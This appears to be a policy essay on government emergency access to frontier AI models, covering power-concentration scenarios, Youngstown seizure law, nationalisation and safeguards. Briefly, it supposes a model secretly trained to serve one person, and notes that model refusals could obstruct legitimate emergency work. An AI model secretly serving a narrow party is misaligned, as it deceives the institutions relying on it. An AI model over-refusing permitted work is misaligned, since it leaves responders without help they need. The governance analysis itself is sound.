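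- A leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone.
- Somebody trains a model to serve them secretly, and institutions adopt it without knowing.
- A few people get exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, strategy or weapons design.

Emergency access could contribute to the first and third. The three researchers expect less scrutiny in a crisis, when a head of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly. In one of their scenarios, a leader with exclusive access secretly attacks critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify emergency powers. Victims of the imagined weekend attack would have no quick way to rule out that their own leader was behind it.

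In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought these dangers required far more capable AI than existed then. Models have since become much better at hacking, one of the abilities on their list, but taking over a country requires much more than hacking.

Denying the government access to the strongest models would not remove the danger, because company executives would still have them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of their company's next system and begin to pursue their own ends.

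Forethought proposes sharing dangerous abilities among several trusted parties and never leaving them with only one. Standing access could help if it extended to several agencies, outside auditors and legislators from all the main parties. It would increase the risk of commandeering if every request went through one office that answered only to the president. In the weekend attack, CISA's analysts need accounts for reading logs and testing repairs, but the president does not need a personal copy of any model.

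### Suppliers' power over the government

A government that relies on a few companies gives them power over it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a paper from November 2026, argues that AI raises a state's capacity while making its leaders dependent on AI agents and their providers. The paper is mainly about civilian control of armed forces, but an agency could similarly become unable to handle a cyberattack without one developer's model. The developer could then get a better price or softer regulation without threatening anyone.

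Cloud companies have some of this power too. The Cairo Review cites public reports that Amazon Web Services alerted officials to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the June restrictions, and suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators".

The usual reply is to buy from several suppliers, which works only if their services can fail separately. Suppose an agency has three backups:

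- Developer A's model on cloud X
- Developer B's model on cloud X
- Developer C's model on cloud Y

Clouds X and Y could cut off access to all three developers by withdrawing together. If developer C moved to cloud X, cloud X could do so alone, even though the agency still had contracts with three developers. Mathematicians call a group that includes at least one member of every set a hitting set. Here, it is a group of companies that could together cut off all access, and the agency should want the smallest such group to be as large as possible. Adding an open-weight model on the agency's own machine is cheap and would help, because no company can withdraw it.

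### The law on seizing a company

The government's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapsed in 1953. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the Act since 1950, and none has restored that power. Without a statute, a president would have to rely on the Constitution to requisition property, and the Supreme Court rejected such an attempt in 1952.

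On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on to run them for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court's majority held that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. It found that being commander-in-chief did not entitle him to seize private property to prevent a strike. Congress had considered authorising emergency seizures in labour disputes in 1947 and rejected the idea.

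Later courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he argued that a president's power is weakest when Congress has opposed its use. Congress's 2009 repeal of the requisition title would therefore count against a president who seized a data centre.

The ruling would give an AI company little protection in a short emergency. A district judge blocked the steel seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended that order the same day, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 2 June. The government held the mills for 55 days, far longer than the weekend attack lasted.

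Truman also had other powers. He returned the mills at once, and the union went on strike. The strike lasted fifty days, until he threatened to use the Selective Service Act, according to Constituting America's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)*. That Act still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces, though the Act's wording suits chips better than a hosted model. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war, but it is unclear whether a data centre counts as such a facility.

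Congress could pass a new law allowing seizure, and the Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay "just compensation" for whatever it took. The dissenting justices in the steel case thought this protected the owners well enough. The majority doubted that owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure and expected many of their losses to be hard or impossible to measure.

Model weights would be even harder to price than steel mills. The developer would keep its own copy but lose exclusive control. A court could value that loss at the cost of training the model, the profits the developer expected or the fall in its share price, and these could differ by billions of dollars. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that even a rule forcing developers to publish trade secrets could be unconstitutional. A developer that had to show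 its secrets to only a few officials would probably have a weaker claim, unless the secrets leaked.

### Nationalisation by stages

The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will gain control of AI developers gradually. The government would start with reporting and testing, then gain a say over who may use new models, and later add classified development and government priority for computing capacity. Government ownership would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis intervened. The most likely result would resemble the defence industry, with private owners, heavy public dependence and government priority in an emergency.

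This view seems too broad, because it treats most arrangements for emergency access as steps towards nationalisation. A company that can end its contract without punishment is in a very different position from one that must ask permission to sell its product. The informal pressure over releases in 2026 was closer to nationalisation than any priority contract would be.

The government is also considering part-ownership. President Trump told TIME in October that the United States might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government already owns 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. *The Shareholder President*, a law review article, objects that no emergency justified that purchase, no law authorised it and the government set no date for selling. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control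 of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In 1952, President Truman had to justify taking over steel mills by citing soldiers' need for ammunition, and the Supreme Court still ruled against him.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half the stock of the major AI companies. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking the shares would violate the Fifth Amendment.

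The arguments for public control are serious. Unlike AI companies, elected governments answer to voters. Forethought accepts that a single national project could ease the race between developers, spend more on safety and guard model weights better. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially, which would preserve their work for the public. Moving to public control in stages would let officials learn from each step and stop if it went badly.

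Opponents expect politics to make the result worse. R Street Institute warns that companies would compete to please officials instead of customers, and that a government with a stake in AI models could influence what they say. The best researchers might leave. A single project would also give one group the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear, so they advise against centralising unless other risks make it necessary.

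Gradual nationalisation could leave the government in control without anyone having decided that it should be, because each step can be too small to prompt a vote in Congress or a claim for compensation. Ownership would also add very little to emergency access. Responding to the weekend attack requires priority on 6,400 chips for three days, which a contract can provide.

### The safeguards, one by one

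**Narrowly defined triggers** keep officials from treating an ordinary dispute as an emergency. Truman's steel order relied on a national emergency he had declared almost 16 months earlier, over the Korean War. A later president could use the cyber emergency first declared in 2015 in the same way. A better trigger would be an event outsiders can check, such as confirmed disruption at 100 hospitals or utilities.

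With **time limits**, emergency access ends unless an official acts to extend it. Truman's order had no time limit and would have ended when the Commerce Secretary saw no further need for it. Expiry cannot bring back copied model weights, so an emergency contract should not include their transfer.

**Compensation** keeps companies in the arrangement, as the participation example shows, and discourages officials from using their access casually if the money comes from their own agency's budget. The contract should set the amounts beforehand so nobody has to calculate the losses afterwards. Compensation does not benefit citizens whom the government spies on.

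Use restrictions protect those citizens most directly. Forethought wants contracts to bar AI from serving partisan ends, partly because a government cannot rewrite a contract by itself, although the 2026 ultimatum showed that it can try. Developers can also train a model to refuse prohibited tasks, which is harder to undo. But badly designed refusals could obstruct real emergency work, so responders should test the model on the tasks they expect to need.

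Reviewers need **usage logs** because a single request often looks innocent. Searching a hospital's software for flaws is the same work whether the user plans to repair it or break in, and the difference may show only across many sessions. The agency should not hold the only copy of the logs, because it could delete them. The developer may not have a copy. Anthropic, for example, could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. An inspector outside the agency could keep a sealed copy. Logs would deter abuse, but they probably would not stop it during the emergency.

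**Independent review** requires a reviewer whom the president cannot dismiss. *The Shareholder President* argues that regulators can no longer fill this role, because the Supreme Court has embraced a theory that gives the president control of the whole executive branch. That leaves judges and Congress's own auditors. A judge on call could approve unusual requests within hours, as judges already do with urgent search warrants, and auditors could examine routine requests afterwards.

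**Reports to the legislature** are the easiest safeguard to adopt but, alone, among the weakest. Truman told Congress about the steel seizure the morning after he ordered it, and twelve days later he wrote again to say that Congress could overrule him. Congress did nothing, and the seizure continued. Reports don't always produce a usable record either. Hudson Institute could find no complete list of the times the government has used the Defense Production Act. Congress would have more control if emergency powers over AI companies ended after 30 days unless both houses voted to extend them.
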